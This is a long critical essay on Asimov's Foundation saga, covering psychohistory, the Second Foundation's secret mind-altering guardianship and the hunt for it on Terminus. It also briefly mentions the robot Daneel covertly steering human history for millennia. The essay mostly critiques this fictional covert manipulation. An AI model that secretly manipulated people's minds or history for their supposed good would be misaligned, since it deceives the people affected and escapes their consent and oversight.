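# Hidden guidance in Asimov's Foundation saga: the Second Foundation and R. Daneel Olivaw

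## The two Foundations, the robot behind them, and the order in which Asimov wrote them

The Foundation saga is a series of science-fiction stories and novels by the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). The first story appeared in 1942 and the last novel in 1993. The saga tells of the collapse of a Galactic Empire and a thousand-year scheme to replace it with a second one. For much of that time, the people who carry out the scheme do not know who is managing them. Hidden guidance means steering a society's history without its members' knowledge. One guide is the Second Foundation, a secret society of psychologists who can sense and alter other people's minds. Another is the robot behind the psychologists, R. Daneel Olivaw (the R. stands for "robot"), whom Asimov brought into the saga only in the 1980s.

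### Psychohistory and the Seldon Plan

The scheme rests on psychohistory, an invented science of prediction. Asimov defines it in *The Foundation Trilogy* through an entry in an imaginary encyclopedia, which opens chapter 4 of the first part of *Foundation*. The entry defines psychohistory as the branch of mathematics that deals with how large groups of people react to fixed social and economic stimuli. It requires that the group be large enough for statistics to apply, and that it be unaware of the analysis so that its reactions are "truly random".

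Psychohistory is often compared to the physics of a gas. *Psychohistory* (2025) suggests that an equation might predict the future state of a civilisation as it does that of a cloud of gas particles, if the population is on the scale of 75 billion. Nobody can follow one molecule, but the pressure of the whole gas obeys a simple law because the molecules' departures from the average cancel out. In ordinary statistics, the random departures of N independent units shrink, relative to the total, roughly as 1/√N. That is about one part in 270,000 for 75 billion people, and one part in a billion for the Empire's "nearly a quintillion". The trilogy itself uses more familiar images. The prologue to *Foundation and Empire* uses the rebound of a billiard ball, and the prologue to *Second Foundation* uses mobs, adding that accuracy grows with the size of the mob.

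The square-root rule also helps explain the second condition, because the rule holds only while the units act independently. If everyone hears the forecast, they may all react at once and in the same direction, and the departures then add up instead of cancelling. The mathematics therefore requires secrecy even before anyone offers a moral or political reason for it.

Psychohistory cannot predict one person, but Asimov is not strict about this. Hari Seldon, the mathematician who perfects the science, puts his own chance of execution at 1.7%, and his lawyer gives a young colleague a 77.2% chance of coming through a trial well. The colleague objects that calculations about one man mean nothing, and by the rules of the science he is right.

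At that trial, in chapter 6 of the same part, Seldon explains what his equations show. The Empire has stood for 12,000 years and is dying of bureaucracy, rigid caste and lost curiosity. Its capital, the city-planet Trantor, will lie in ruins within three centuries. War and ignorance will then last 30,000 years before a second empire arises. Seldon cannot prevent the fall, because a trend involving so many people has enormous inertia, and only a comparable number of people or a very long time can change it. But a small deflection at the right moment could cut the 30,000 years to 1,000. The Seldon Plan is the course of history over those 1,000 years, from the fall of the first Empire to the rise of the second.

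To carry out the Plan, Seldon creates two Foundations "at opposite ends of the Galaxy". The First Foundation is a colony of physical scientists on Terminus, a metal-poor planet at the galaxy's rim. Everyone knows of it, and Seldon tells the court that its purpose is to compile an encyclopedia of all human knowledge. He reveals almost nothing about the Second Foundation. Its members are psychologists who guard the Plan and correct it, and the reader learns only at the end of the trilogy that they live on Trantor.

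Seldon deceives the First Foundation from its first day. The court thinks it is punishing him by exiling his followers to Terminus. In chapter 8 he admits in private that he spent two and a half years preparing the move and provoked the sentence, because twenty thousand families would not have gone to the end of the galaxy willingly. Fifty years later, in chapter 7 of Part II, the dead Seldon tells the colonists in a recording played in a vault on Terminus that the encyclopedia "is a fraud, and always has been". Their real work is to found the Second Empire. He has arranged their situation so that each crisis will leave them only one course of action, and he won't describe the crises in advance because knowing about them would give the colonists more freedom of action than his psychology could handle. He also mentions, in half a sentence, a companion Foundation at the other end of the galaxy.

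The colonists take this calmly. Later generations treat the Plan as a promise of victory, and the First Foundation grows from a threatened outpost into the strongest power in its part of the galaxy. Its people have known almost from the beginning that someone planned their history, but they have not yet had to consider that the planners might have living successors who continue the work by influencing individual minds.

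### The Mule

Some three centuries after Seldon, a conqueror who calls himself the Mule breaks the Plan. He is a mutant who can sense and change emotions, and psychohistory made no allowance for one man with such a power. In the last chapter of *Foundation and Empire*, he describes other people's minds as dials, each with a pointer showing the prevailing emotion. He can turn the pointer where he likes and fix it there for good. In the terms of the later novels, he is a mentalic, and the change he makes is an adjustment.

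The First Foundation falls to the Mule almost without a fight. In *The Foundation Trilogy by Isaac Asimov*, Gunn (2022) recounts how Seldon's recording appears in the vault on schedule and shows that psychohistory has not foreseen this crisis. The Mule is travelling with a party of Foundation refugees, disguised as his own runaway clown, and his concerts on an instrument called the Visi-Sonor have already spread defeatism on Terminus. He forces one of the refugees, the psychologist Ebling Mis, to work himself to death searching for the Second Foundation, the only power that might still stop him. Mis finds its location, but Bayta Darell, who has just realised who the clown is, shoots him before he can reveal it. The Mule had never adjusted her emotions, because she was the one person who liked him without being made to.

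*Second Foundation* opens five years later and shows what adjustment is like from the inside. Han Pritcher, once a determined enemy of the Mule, now serves him as a general. He knows that the Mule changed him and does not mind, and Asimov treats this contentment as a prime symptom of the change. Since a mentalic's victim can be sincerely satisfied, sincere satisfaction with a mentalic guide is poor evidence that the guide has left one's mind alone. "The human mind resents control," the Mule tells Pritcher, adding that he himself would be dead the next minute if he released the general.

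The Second Foundation's leaders, the Speakers, calculate that the odds against them would have been 96.3% if the Mule had reached them in his first rush. Bayta saved them by chance. They now decide to let him find them "in a sense". One of their agents, Bail Channis, joins the search and leads him to the remote planet Rossem, where the First Speaker, the head of the Second Foundation, confronts him. As Gunn explains it, other psychologists have gone to the Mule's capital to stir up rebellion while he is away. This news momentarily confuses the Mule, which lets the First Speaker enter his mind and reconstruct his memories. The Mule goes home and rules peacefully for the rest of his life.

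The Plan resumes on Terminus, but its people have learned from their defeat that a person can control minds, which Seldon never meant them to know. They had known the Second Foundation only as a phrase in an old recording. The Mule's long search for it, and the fact that something stopped him, convince them that it is a real power with the same kind of ability. Within two generations, a group on Terminus sets out to find and destroy it.

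### The Three Laws and the detective's partner

Daneel comes from a different set of stories. In the 1940s, alongside the Foundation tales, Asimov was writing about robots whose makers build three rules into their brains. He first set out these Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround", which appeared in March 1942, two months before the first Foundation story:

1. A robot must never injure a human being, and must not let one come to harm by failing to act.
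2. A robot must obey the orders of human beings, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The Laws have a strict order of priority and concern human beings as individuals. They don't cover humanity as a whole, so Asimov much later added the Zeroth Law, which places humanity above any single person.

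Daneel first appeared in *The Caves of Steel*, a detective novel that a magazine serialised in 1953 and Doubleday published as a book in 1954. It is set on Earth about three thousand years from now. Eight billion people live there in enclosed cities and detest robots, while the Spacers, descendants of earlier emigrants, live comfortably on fifty other worlds with robots to serve them. When a Spacer is murdered near New York, the police officer Elijah Baley has to investigate with Daneel, a robot that the victim built to look like himself and that nobody can tell from a man by sight. The two work together again in *The Naked Sun* (1957). Daneel can read a person's emotional state from the activity of the brain, but he cannot alter it until *Robots and Empire* (1985), when he acquires that power from another robot.

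The first of these books already includes some covert steering. A faction of Spacers wants Earth's people to settle new planets, which it believes would be good for humanity. One of its leaders gives Baley a drug that makes him open to suggestion and then argues the case to him. Daneel later tries to influence a second man with suggestive remarks. But human beings run this small operation, with a robot as their assistant, and in 1954 it had no connection with Seldon or Terminus.

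### Order of writing, order of story

Asimov (1986), in *The Story Behind "The Foundation"*, dates the idea to 1 August 1941, when he was on his way to see John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, without a plot to offer. He had read Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* twice, and he proposed a story about the fall of a galactic empire. Eight stories followed between May 1942 and January 1950. By 1948 he was tired of the series and tried to end it by revealing where the Second Foundation was. Campbell made him change the ending and promise one more story. Asimov reluctantly wrote that last story, about the hunt for the Second Foundation.

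Gnome Press, a small publisher, then collected the stories in three books between 1951 and 1953 and asked Asimov for a new opening. That opening, which contains Seldon's trial and the encyclopedia's definition of psychohistory, was the last part of the trilogy he wrote.

He left the series there for about thirty years. Early in 1981 Doubleday contracted him for a new Foundation novel with an advance of $50,000, which he says was far more than he was used to. He reread the trilogy with some dismay, because it consisted of conversations and nothing seemed to happen. The critic James Gunn's remark that the appeal lay in the "permutations and reversals of ideas" reassured him. *Foundation's Edge* came out in October 1982 and became a bestseller. Doubleday at once signed him for more, and Asimov (1986) recalls in the preface to *Foundation and Earth* that he wrote two robot novels, the second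 of which was *Robots and Empire*, before he went back to the Foundation.

| First published | Work | Place in the story | Time of the action | Daneel's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1950 | Eight magazine stories, later most of the trilogy | 5 | About 50 to 377 years after the founding of Terminus | None |
| 1953 | *Second Foundation* (book of the last two magazine stories) | 5, closing part | About 315 to 377 years after the founding | None |
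| 1953–1954 | *The Caves of Steel* | 1 | About 3,000 years from now | Baley's partner |
| 1982 | *Foundation's Edge* | 6 | 498 years after the founding | Does not appear |
| 1985 | *Robots and Empire* | 2 | Two centuries after *The Caves of Steel* | A central character |
| 1986 | *Foundation and Earth* | 7 | Directly after *Foundation's Edge* | Revealed as the hidden guide |
| 1988 | *Prelude to Foundation* | 3 | About 50 years before the founding | Urges Seldon, under other names, to develop psychohistory |
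| 1993 | *Forward the Foundation* | 4 | From about 40 years before the founding to Seldon's death | Protects Seldon's early work |

Daneel is active some twenty thousand years before Seldon and encourages Seldon's work, but Asimov added him to the saga after both Foundations. When Asimov wrote the hunt for the Second Foundation at the end of the 1940s, Daneel did not exist in any story, and the Second Foundation had nobody above it. The characters in that story can be read as reacting to a robot, even unknowingly, only in light of books that appeared more than thirty years later. Asimov conceded in the author's note to *Prelude to Foundation* that his future history might not be completely consistent, since he had not planned it to be.

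His reasons for joining the two series are less certain. The SF Encyclopedia suggests that his own scepticism about psychohistory may have played a part, and calls the result an anticlimax, because the Plan's success turns out to depend on mind-controlling robots behind the scenes. The advance and the bestseller list explain why he wrote more books, but not why he put a robot in them. In *Lectio praecursoria* (2017), the literary scholar Jari Käkelä sees a habit in Asimov's fiction, where power elites often turn out to be controlled by even more hidden elites. Daneel fits that pattern, and is also the sort of reversal that Gunn had praised.

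Twice in the merged saga, some of the people being guided learn, or become convinced, that a hidden guide exists. About 377 years after the founding, citizens of Terminus conclude that the Second Foundation is tampering with them, and they try to wipe it out. Some 120 years later, Golan Trevize, a politician also from Terminus, finds Daneel on Earth's moon and learns that the robot has influenced human history for twenty thousand years, on a scale the Second Foundation never approached. Trevize largely accepts this and confirms his earlier choice of Galaxia, a single mind that would take in the whole galaxy. Both guides work in secret, alter minds, and say they do it for humanity's good. Why do the citizens of Terminus try to exterminate one guide, while Trevize consents to the other?

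## The Second Foundation's case for guiding in secret

The Second Foundation has an argument for staying hidden, and part of it is a forecast of how people on Terminus will behave if they learn about their guides. Asimov sets it out in two conversations in *Second Foundation*, in chapter 8 ("Seldon's Plan") and chapter 10 ("Approaching Crisis"). About half a century after the Mule's conquests, the First Speaker is starting an apprentice, whom Asimov calls only the Student, on the training of a Speaker. He shows the young man the Prime Radiant, a small black cube that holds the whole Plan and throws its equations onto the walls. Then he asks what the Plan is for, and why the First Foundation above all must not know that the Second exists. As numbered premises, their answers come to this:

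1. Psychohistory can predict a population only while the population does not know the predictions.
2. The Plan is imperfect and events drift away from it, so somebody has to keep correcting the course.
3. Only trained mentalics can make the corrections.
4. Psychologists are to lead the Second Empire.
5. People today would resent such a ruling class, fear it and fight it if they saw it coming.
6. The guides must therefore stay hidden.

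The two men say nearly all of this outright. They take the claim about mentalics for granted. Bail Channis, the agent who led the Mule astray, had already stated it in chapter 6 when he told the Mule who guards the Plan: "Only we!"

The Student at first defends secrecy on statistical grounds alone, and he senses that this is not enough. The First Speaker agrees and tells him, "It is the Second Foundation itself which must be hidden, not simply the Plan." His reason is that society would not yet tolerate rule by psychologists. He adds that nobody has ever made this point in the classroom.

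### The empire the psychologists mean to lead

The guardians want the Plan to do more than shorten a dark age, which is the purpose outsiders know. The Student explains that mankind has advanced mainly through physical technology and has left the control of self and society to chance or to vague ethical intuition. No culture has ever been more than about 55% stable, and even that came with great misery. Asimov does not say how anyone measures stability. The Plan is supposed to produce a civilisation based on mental science, which has practically no chance of arising by itself.

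Many people can take part in physical science and everyone sees its benefits, but only a tiny minority can lead in mental science, whose benefits are harder to see. Government by that minority would be a "benevolent dictatorship of the mentally best". The majority would resent it, and the rulers could keep it stable only by forcing everyone else down to the level of brutes, which the Student calls repugnant. The Plan avoids this by using the remaining 600 years to prepare mankind for such leaders while the Second Foundation trains them. The First Foundation builds the political union, and the Second supplies a "ready-made ruling class".

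Seldon therefore hid more from the colonists than the existence of guardians, since he told them in his recording that they would found the Second Empire but not that other people would govern it. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, compares the arrangement to the ideal city of Plato's *Republic*. The Second Foundation corresponds to the philosophers who rule, the First to the class that defends the city, and the rest of the galaxy to the class that trades. Unlike the colonists, Plato's citizens know who rules them, although he would have them believe a myth about why.

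### What the guardians expect exposure to do

The First Speaker also sets the Student a problem. At a fork in the Plan about fifty years earlier, history took a path whose probability was under 1%. The Student must work out how long the divergence can continue before nobody can correct it, and how it will end. The Student realises that the fork is the Mule, and that stopping him exposed the Second Foundation. A week later, the Student returns to explain the consequences.

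He has found that most people will relax. Before the Mule, they knew a Plan existed but not how or when it would succeed, and this mix of confidence and uncertainty made them work as hard as they could. Now they know that somebody watches every step and will not let them fall, so they will let others carry them "upon a litter". This alone would ruin the Plan, because it depends on their own effort.

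The Student thinks it very probable that a minority will instead turn actively against the Second Foundation once they know of its guardianship and control. He derives this from "Korillov's Theorem", which Asimov never explains. He also sees a smaller chance that the First Foundation will take up psychology, and the First Speaker coolly tells him that it already has.

The guardians foresee both complacent reliance and hostility, and they expect reliance to be much more common. The people who later hunt them belong to the hostile minority, but Asimov also shows the complacent majority. In chapter 7, fourteen-year-old Arcadia Darell, Bayta's granddaughter, writes a school essay dismissing fear of the Second Foundation as superstition. In chapter 9 we learn that the broadcaster Jole Turbor attacked his fellow citizens' blind faith in the Second Foundation's protection until the government took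 him off the air. In the last chapter, though, the First Speaker implies that many people felt both. He says that the people of Terminus relied on the Second Foundation even though they hated and envied its supposed superiority.

They have discovered a protector with alarming powers, but not that it intends to supply their rulers. The prediction that society would fight a ruling class of psychologists therefore applies only if they learn of this plan, which most of them never do.

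At the time of these conversations, the Plan has a 21.4% chance of success. The First Speaker hopes to raise that chance by making the First Foundation believe that it has destroyed the Second.

### Does the mathematics require hidden guides?

The ignorance condition justifies less secrecy than the guardians need. The Student says predictions fail if a sizeable group learns "key details of the Plan" and acts on them. People on Terminus knew for centuries that Seldon had planned their history, and the early crises still came out as he had calculated. A central bank can likewise name its committee members without revealing next month's interest rate. On statistical grounds alone, the Second Foundation could have lived openly and kept only its equations secret.

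Knowing about the guardians changes how people behave, and the Student has just calculated how. A population that knows of the Second Foundation is still largely predictable, though the guides lose some precision. The First Speaker admits that he now has to deal with individuals and that one person's unexpected act could destroy the Plan. The larger problem is that the population will predictably do the wrong thing, so secrecy protects the result the guides want more than it protects their ability to forecast.

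The condition also causes trouble for the guardians. Mark Rosenfelder points out in his essay *Psychohistory* that psychohistory supposedly cannot handle a world with psychohistorians in it, which would mean that the Second Foundation cannot predict its own actions. He also imagines someone practising the science a thousand years before Seldon. This person either fails to foresee psychohistory, and is badly wrong about everything after it, or foresees it and knows that the forecasts become worthless from that point. The guardians can escape the problem only if nobody else learns the science. This gives Seldon a good reason to keep psychologists off Terminus, and the Student a good reason to despair when he hears that psychology has revived there.

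The same monopoly supports the claim that only mentalics can correct the Plan. In chapter 6, the First Speaker of the Mule's time says that the power to sense emotions is latent in every human brain, and that the Second Foundation recovers it by training. Mentalics must therefore be scarce partly because the Second Foundation keeps the training secret. The Student says that only a tiny minority is born with a different ability, the ability to lead in mental science. Neither conversation explains how the guardians could know this about a public they have never offered to train.

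### A plan in constant repair

The First Speaker admits that Seldon's Plan is "neither complete nor correct" and was only the best that anyone could do at the time. More than a dozen generations of guardians have since compared its equations with events, and they have learned enough to do Seldon's job better than he did.

Every future Speaker must contribute an original amendment to the Plan. Five boards check the mathematics, and the candidate then defends the amendment against a merciless attack. Two years later it goes through another examination, just as detailed. If it survives, it enters the Plan without its author's name. The First Speaker's amendment concerns a struggle between rivals for control of the Second Empire, nearly four centuries in the future. He found a 12.64% chance that the rivals would compromise, showed that this would lead to worse civil wars than no compromise, and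 worked out how to prevent the compromise.

Most sciences would benefit from such reviewing. But the guardians also have to correct people, and they are much less sure how to do that. Since the Mule, they have adjusted the minds of a few outsiders and sent out agents who are not allowed to depart from their instructions. When the Student says that this sounds like a desperate guess, the First Speaker replies only that it is "an intelligent guess".

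Rosenfelder takes the repairs to Seldon's Plan as evidence against psychohistory. Seldon claimed to see a thousand years ahead in detail and thirty thousand in outline, yet his Plan went off course within three centuries. The Mule alone might be bad luck, but Rosenfelder counts two individuals who overturned galactic history in that time. The other is Seldon, who by himself decides whether a dark age of 30,000 years takes place. Seldon could also have tested his equations only on the past, and 12,000 years of Empire were poor preparation for predicting a galaxy without one. Rosenfelder considers the Second Foundation's handling of surprises "direct action" and not a success for psychohistory. He thinks the Plan does give the First Foundation confidence, but that requires only that people believe in it.

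He is right that the repairs cannot count as successful predictions, but the Plan still has value because the guardians need it to guide their corrections. Channis tells the Mule that Seldon never meant to leave a finished product, and that the Plan was always supposed to evolve through the Second Foundation's work. This defence is reasonable. But if the result depends on the guardians as well as on the equations, they can't present themselves as mere servants of historical necessity, and it matters a great deal whether their judgement is sound.

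### Judges in their own cause

Most of us would distrust any other group that reasoned as the guardians do. They have concluded that mankind needs psychologists to lead it and that they themselves should train those psychologists. They will also decide when mankind is ready, and until then they keep the question secret from everyone else.

Personal ambition is an unlikely motive. No living Speaker will rule anything, since the Second Empire is 600 years away, and they leave their names off their best work. But people can also be partial to an institution, and the training encourages this. A Speaker must love the Plan as "life and breath", so someone who understood it perfectly but doubted that psychologists should rule would presumably not qualify. Students grow up in seclusion with "all knowledge" filtered before it reaches them, and this Student, among the best of his generation, had no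 idea that the Plan was close to failure. The five boards may be very good at finding mistakes in the equations, but they are badly placed to find one in the aim if everyone on them has passed the same test of devotion.

The First Speaker asks whether any Second Empire would do, so long as it came on time. The Student says no. Several different empires might form between 900 and 1,700 years after the Plan began, and only one of them is the right one. Yet even the latest would cut the 30,000 years between empires by 28,300, about 98% of the 29,000-year reduction Seldon described at his trial. Asimov doesn't describe the other empires, but in this conversation leadership by mental science distinguishes the right one, so nearly all of the reduction seems possible without such leadership. The Second Foundation might reply that the other empires would be unstable and soon fall, which may be true,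 but nobody else can check the calculation.

Rosenfelder finds the prospect chilling and compares the Speakers to a Politburo. Their subjects cannot confront them, argue with them or remove them. Worse, the Speakers can erase a person's disagreement and leave the person happy about it, so it is hard to say what it would mean for mankind to become "ready" for psychologists. People might accept them after long experience of good government, or because the psychologists had adjusted them, and their contentment, like Han Pritcher's under the Mule, would not show which had happened.

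### Elkins: only the elite is free

Charles Elkins makes the fullest attack on the guardians' position, in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*. Writing from a Marxist point of view, he thinks the trilogy fascinates readers because it resembles historical materialism, Marx's theory that history follows discoverable laws rooted in how people produce what they need. But he thinks Asimov adopted the crude version current in the 1930s, in which the laws work themselves out whatever anyone does, so that people become pawns of history instead of making it. The Second Empire will arrive whether or not most people want it, which leaves the reader with a sense of fatalism.

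On this account, only the people who understand the Plan are free, because only they can calculate the alternatives and intervene. Elkins finds "supreme contempt" for everyone else, both among these people and in the novels themselves, and cites the fanatic hordes, the featureless mobs, and a First Speaker who has spent twenty-five years forcing "stubborn and stupid human beings" back to the path. Even Salvor Hardin, the First Foundation's early hero, says that Seldon worked with "blind mobs" who could not foresee the results of their own actions. Elkins sees this as a society ranked by merit, in which the majority surrenders its freedom to a "techno-bureaucratic elite", and likens it to the one proposed by the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, in which a council of scientists, engineers and artists would direct human destiny because its members were geniuses.

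Elkins objects most deeply to the secrecy. He says that Marx and Engels treated the laws of history as tendencies, which people could change once they understood the process. Understanding sets people free, so everyone must be able to acquire it. People who don't understand the laws are at their mercy, which from a Marxist standpoint is the essence of slavery. Seldon's science, by contrast, works only while the people it describes remain ignorant. Elkins also points out that the characters confuse prediction with control. Ducem Barr, an old patrician in *Foundation and Empire*, says that Seldon's laws both "govern and predict" what the masses do. But the laws can only predict, and it is the guardians who govern, by keeping the Plan secret and stepping in when events go wrong.

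Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The hordes and mobs come from *Foundation and Empire*, in which no member of the Second Foundation speaks, and the line about stupid human beings gives the First Speaker's thoughts, which need not be Asimov's. The elite is also less free than Elkins suggests. Its agents dare not improvise, and Channis let his colleagues alter his mind so thoroughly that he believed his own false story. Still, the main charge is sound. The people who are supposed to benefit from the Plan have no say in its purpose, and after a thousand years they will be led by people trained in mental science, with no promise that they will share in it. Käkelä, in *Managing and Manipulating History*, notes that Asimov hardly argues for the elite's benevolence and seems to think that science and reason guarantee it.

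### The suffering the Plan would prevent

The best reply from within the novels is the size of the disaster. The Plan would shorten the dark age by 29,000 years, or about a thousand generations. The Empire will fall whether or not people understand why, and educating the public might come too late or spoil the only remedy. Even if the Plan has only a 21.4% chance of success and failure means the full 30,000 years, it still saves about 6,200 years on average, which is longer than recorded history.

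The guardians apply this reasoning to their own actions. They had set up the planet Tazenda as a decoy, and when the Mule's fleet attacked it, as they had foreseen, millions died. In chapter 6 the First Speaker of the time says that his people evacuated as many of the inhabitants as they could, and that the alternative was far greater destruction across the galaxy for centuries. He blames himself, with what Asimov calls "almost a self-horror", so he doesn't hold the victims in contempt. But nobody asked the people of Tazenda, and almost any sacrifice will seem worth making if it prevents 29,000 years of misery.

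Trantor fell within the three centuries that Seldon gave it, which is some reason to trust his figures, but nobody can test his prediction of a 30,000-year dark age once the Plan is under way. The appeal to suffering supports shortening the dark age much better than it supports rule by psychologists afterwards, unless the guardians are also right that no other empire would last.

### Could the guardians announce their policy?

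A principle in moral philosophy counts directly against guiding in secret. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the maxim, or rule, behind them is incompatible with publicity. Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) traces the idea from Kant through Kurt Baier to John Rawls, with whom philosophers now mostly associate it. In its later form, the principle requires moral rules to be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use in justifying their conduct to others. The Second Foundation clearly fails this test, because it believes its policy would fail if announced.

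A defender could reply that the test rules out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a raid on a local mafia, which would fail if the state announced the date but is not therefore unjust. The state can still publish the general rule that it keeps such dates secret. The guardians might likewise publish the rule that experts may guide people in secret when nothing else will save them from a catastrophe. But the public would want to know who counts as an expert and who checks them, and Terminus never had that debate. A bolder defender would reject the test altogether. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013) argues that the usual arguments for requiring publicity fail.

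The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher David Luban's suggestion that a policy's failure once people know of it is a sign of injustice only when the failure comes at least partly from morally justifiable grounds. The Student predicted two reactions if people learned of the Plan. By Luban's standard, a collapse would be little evidence of injustice if it happened because people felt safe and stopped making an effort, but strong evidence if it happened because they refused to let hidden psychologists alter their minds and rule their descendants.

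## The First Foundation's case for hunting its guardians

The hostile minority that the Student predicts already exists. In chapter 9 of *Second Foundation*, five men meet in a suburban house on Terminus to plan a search for the Second Foundation, which they regard as an enemy. Their story ran in the magazine *Astounding* from November 1949 to January 1950 as "...And Now You Don't", and became the second part of the book, "Search by the Foundation". Asimov built it as a detective story, with physical evidence, an unreliable witness, false solutions and a trap. Unlike the First Speaker and the Student, who set out their reasons in order, the hunters reveal theirs piecemeal, in outbursts and private thoughts.

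### A flat stretch in the brain waves

The host, Toran Darell, is Bayta's son and the leading electroneurologist of his day, a specialist in the electrical activity of the brain. His guests are the broadcaster Jole Turbor, the retired physicist Elvett Semic, a nervous librarian called Homir Munn who owns the largest private collection of material on the Mule, and Pelleas Anthor, a 29-year-old student of Darell's late colleague Kleise. Darell leaves the windows clear and puts up no screens because he thinks a show of secrecy would attract the enemy's attention fastest. His daughter Arcadia, who prefers to be called Arkady, listens upstairs through a home-made receiver.

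The Empire had neglected brain science, and so had Terminus until the Mule gave it a reason to study the subject. In the fifty years since, its researchers have learned to record the currents of nerve cells in fine detail. Seldon had speculated that such recordings could in theory reveal everything in a mind, even a change in someone's philosophy of life. Anthor insists on recording the brain currents of his host, the other guests and the girl before showing his evidence, and declares all the results satisfactory.

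He then spreads out several dozen recordings of strangers, among them government officials, a psychologist and an industrialist. Each recording has a flat region in the frontal lobe waves, where strong swings should appear. Darell checks the measurements and agrees. Amnesia can only suppress such activity, but here somebody has removed it. Kleise called the pattern the Tamper Plateau. He had looked for it among intellectuals, officials and business leaders, because anyone who wanted to steer history with as few interventions as possible would adjust influential people. He found it in almost one case in a thousand.

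Munn asks whether the plateau might be normal, and how the people who have it behave. Darell, who knows the published cases, is certain that it is artificial. The Mule could also have produced it, but he has been dead for about half a century, so the Second Foundation is the obvious suspect. The evidence about behaviour is much thinner. The group hears of only one case, a powerful financier with a plateau, whose influence led the government to take Turbor off the air.

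### The librarian's mission to Kalgan

The conspirators still don't know where their enemy lives. Anthor suggests searching the Mule's palace on the planet Kalgan. The Mule spent five years looking for the Second Foundation and then stopped, and his papers might show whether he found it. Nobody has touched the palace since he died, because the people of Kalgan believe it is cursed. Anthor suspects that the Second Foundation encouraged this belief, since master psychologists would rather protect a secret with a superstition than burn the papers. The same reasoning would apply to any neglected building, but nobody has a better idea. Munn is a known collector, so he can ask to see the archive without arousing suspicion. He leaves very reluctantly in his small private ship, and Arcadia hides in the luggage compartment.

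Kalgan's ruler, Lord Stettin, does not want to let Munn, a librarian, into the palace. Arcadia has learned from books that a ruler's mistress is the power behind the throne. Over tea, she tells Stettin's mistress, the apparently dim Lady Callia, that the Second Foundation may now want Kalgan to found the new Empire. Callia repeats this to Stettin. Within the hour he has given Munn permission to enter and sent five hundred warships into space on what he calls war games.

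Munn spends two happy weeks in the palace and almost stops stammering, which Arcadia takes as a sign of enthusiasm. Then Stettin refuses to let him leave, and begins to think of Arcadia, who is fourteen, as a future wife from a useful family. Callia smuggles her out. As they part, Arcadia sees a flash of cold amusement in the woman's eyes and realises that Callia belongs to the Second Foundation. On the way to safety, Arcadia also becomes certain that she knows where the Second Foundation is.

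She is afraid to go home in case Callia is using her as a decoy. At the spaceport she presses, "in a dream", the ticket button for Trantor, the planet of her birth. She then runs into Preem Palver, a plump Trantorian, and he and his motherly wife take charge of her. Palver tells Stettin's soldiers that she is his niece and bribes their officer to let them leave.

### A war with Kalgan

Stettin now declares war on the First Foundation. Astounding Science-Fiction (1950) opened the last instalment of the serial with both sides looking at the same map. The mayor of Terminus is close to despair. Kalgan's territory is a compact sphere with the Foundation's wrapped around it, so Kalgan's ships can travel 800 parsecs where the Foundation's must travel 2,500. Darell, relying on his own interpretation of the Seldon Plan, tells the mayor that defeat is impossible.

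Stettin decides to wait, although his First Minister warns him that the Foundation has greater resources and will be stronger in six months. Stettin thinks its people are incapable of preparing because they expect the Second Foundation to save them. He no longer believes the Second Foundation exists, since Munn has told him that the Mule's records show it does not. He would like to publish the proof, but it seems wiser to let the enemy go on hoping for help. He half remembers getting this idea from Callia, who is secretly a Second Foundation agent influencing his thoughts, but he decides that it can't have come from her and thinks no more about it.

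The Foundation wins the decisive battle at Quoriston. Meanwhile, Darell has been building a device with Semic's help, and Palver has reached Terminus with a cargo of food and a five-word message from Arcadia.

### Three answers and a switch

According to SuperSummary's *Second Foundation*, the conspirators disagree about the Second Foundation when they meet again. Munn, home from Kalgan, confident and suddenly fluent, announces that it never existed, but the others test him and find a Tamper Plateau. Anthor says that the enemy must be on Kalgan. Darell thinks both men are wrong.

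Arcadia's message is "A circle has no end." Seldon placed his two Foundations at opposite ends of the galaxy, but the galaxy is a disc, so anyone who follows the rim from Terminus in search of the other end will arrive back at Terminus. Darell concludes that the Second Foundation has been on Terminus all along.

Darell also has a way to test this. In chapter 14 he had privately dismissed Kleise's charts because they could identify only the people whom mentalics had altered, and he "wanted the arm; not the tool." He reasoned that if some people can detect and control emotions, something in the electrical activity of their brains must make it possible, and he set out to deduce what it was and where it would show. His Mind Static device interferes with that extra sense much as jamming interferes with a radio. It causes mentalics severe pain but does not affect ordinary people, and when Darell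 turns it on, Anthor collapses.

Under questioning, Anthor admits that he is an agent of the Second Foundation and that fifty of its members are on Terminus. Retellings disagree about what happens to them. In the summary by Asimov Reviews, Darell locates and destroys the Second Foundation, "or so he thinks", while in other summaries his side only detains its members. Darell hates having other people control his destiny, yet in chapter 21 he considers exiling the prisoners to a planet flooded with Mind Static and sterilising them, so that the Second Foundation dies out within fifty years. He adds that a quiet death might be kinder. In chapter 22 the First Speaker says that the fifty had known they would face death or permanent imprisonment, but the book never reveals which it was.

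Darell is still bothered that his daughter found the answer so easily, just after meeting an enemy agent. When she comes home he records her brain waves, with some dread, and finds no plateau. Terminus celebrates, and Darell reflects that nothing now stands between his people and the Second Empire.

### What the First Speaker tells the Student

The last chapter reverses nearly all of this. The Second Foundation is intact, and its leaders planned the whole affair fifteen years earlier. The First Speaker calls the fifty agents martyrs. They volunteered, and their colleagues could not adjust their minds to strengthen their resolve, because the adjustment might have been detected. When the Student asks whether fewer would have been enough, the First Speaker tells him that fifty was the lowest number anyone would have believed, and that by strict calculation they needed seventy-five.

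The guardians arranged the war as well. The Mule had badly damaged the First Foundation's confidence, and a victory over an ordinary enemy would restore it. The victory had to come first because people still relied on the Second Foundation for protection, and they would have panicked if they had believed it destroyed before Stettin attacked. After winning, they could do without it. The First Speaker expects them to lose interest in brain science now that they see nobody to use it against, and to forget Mind Static within a century.

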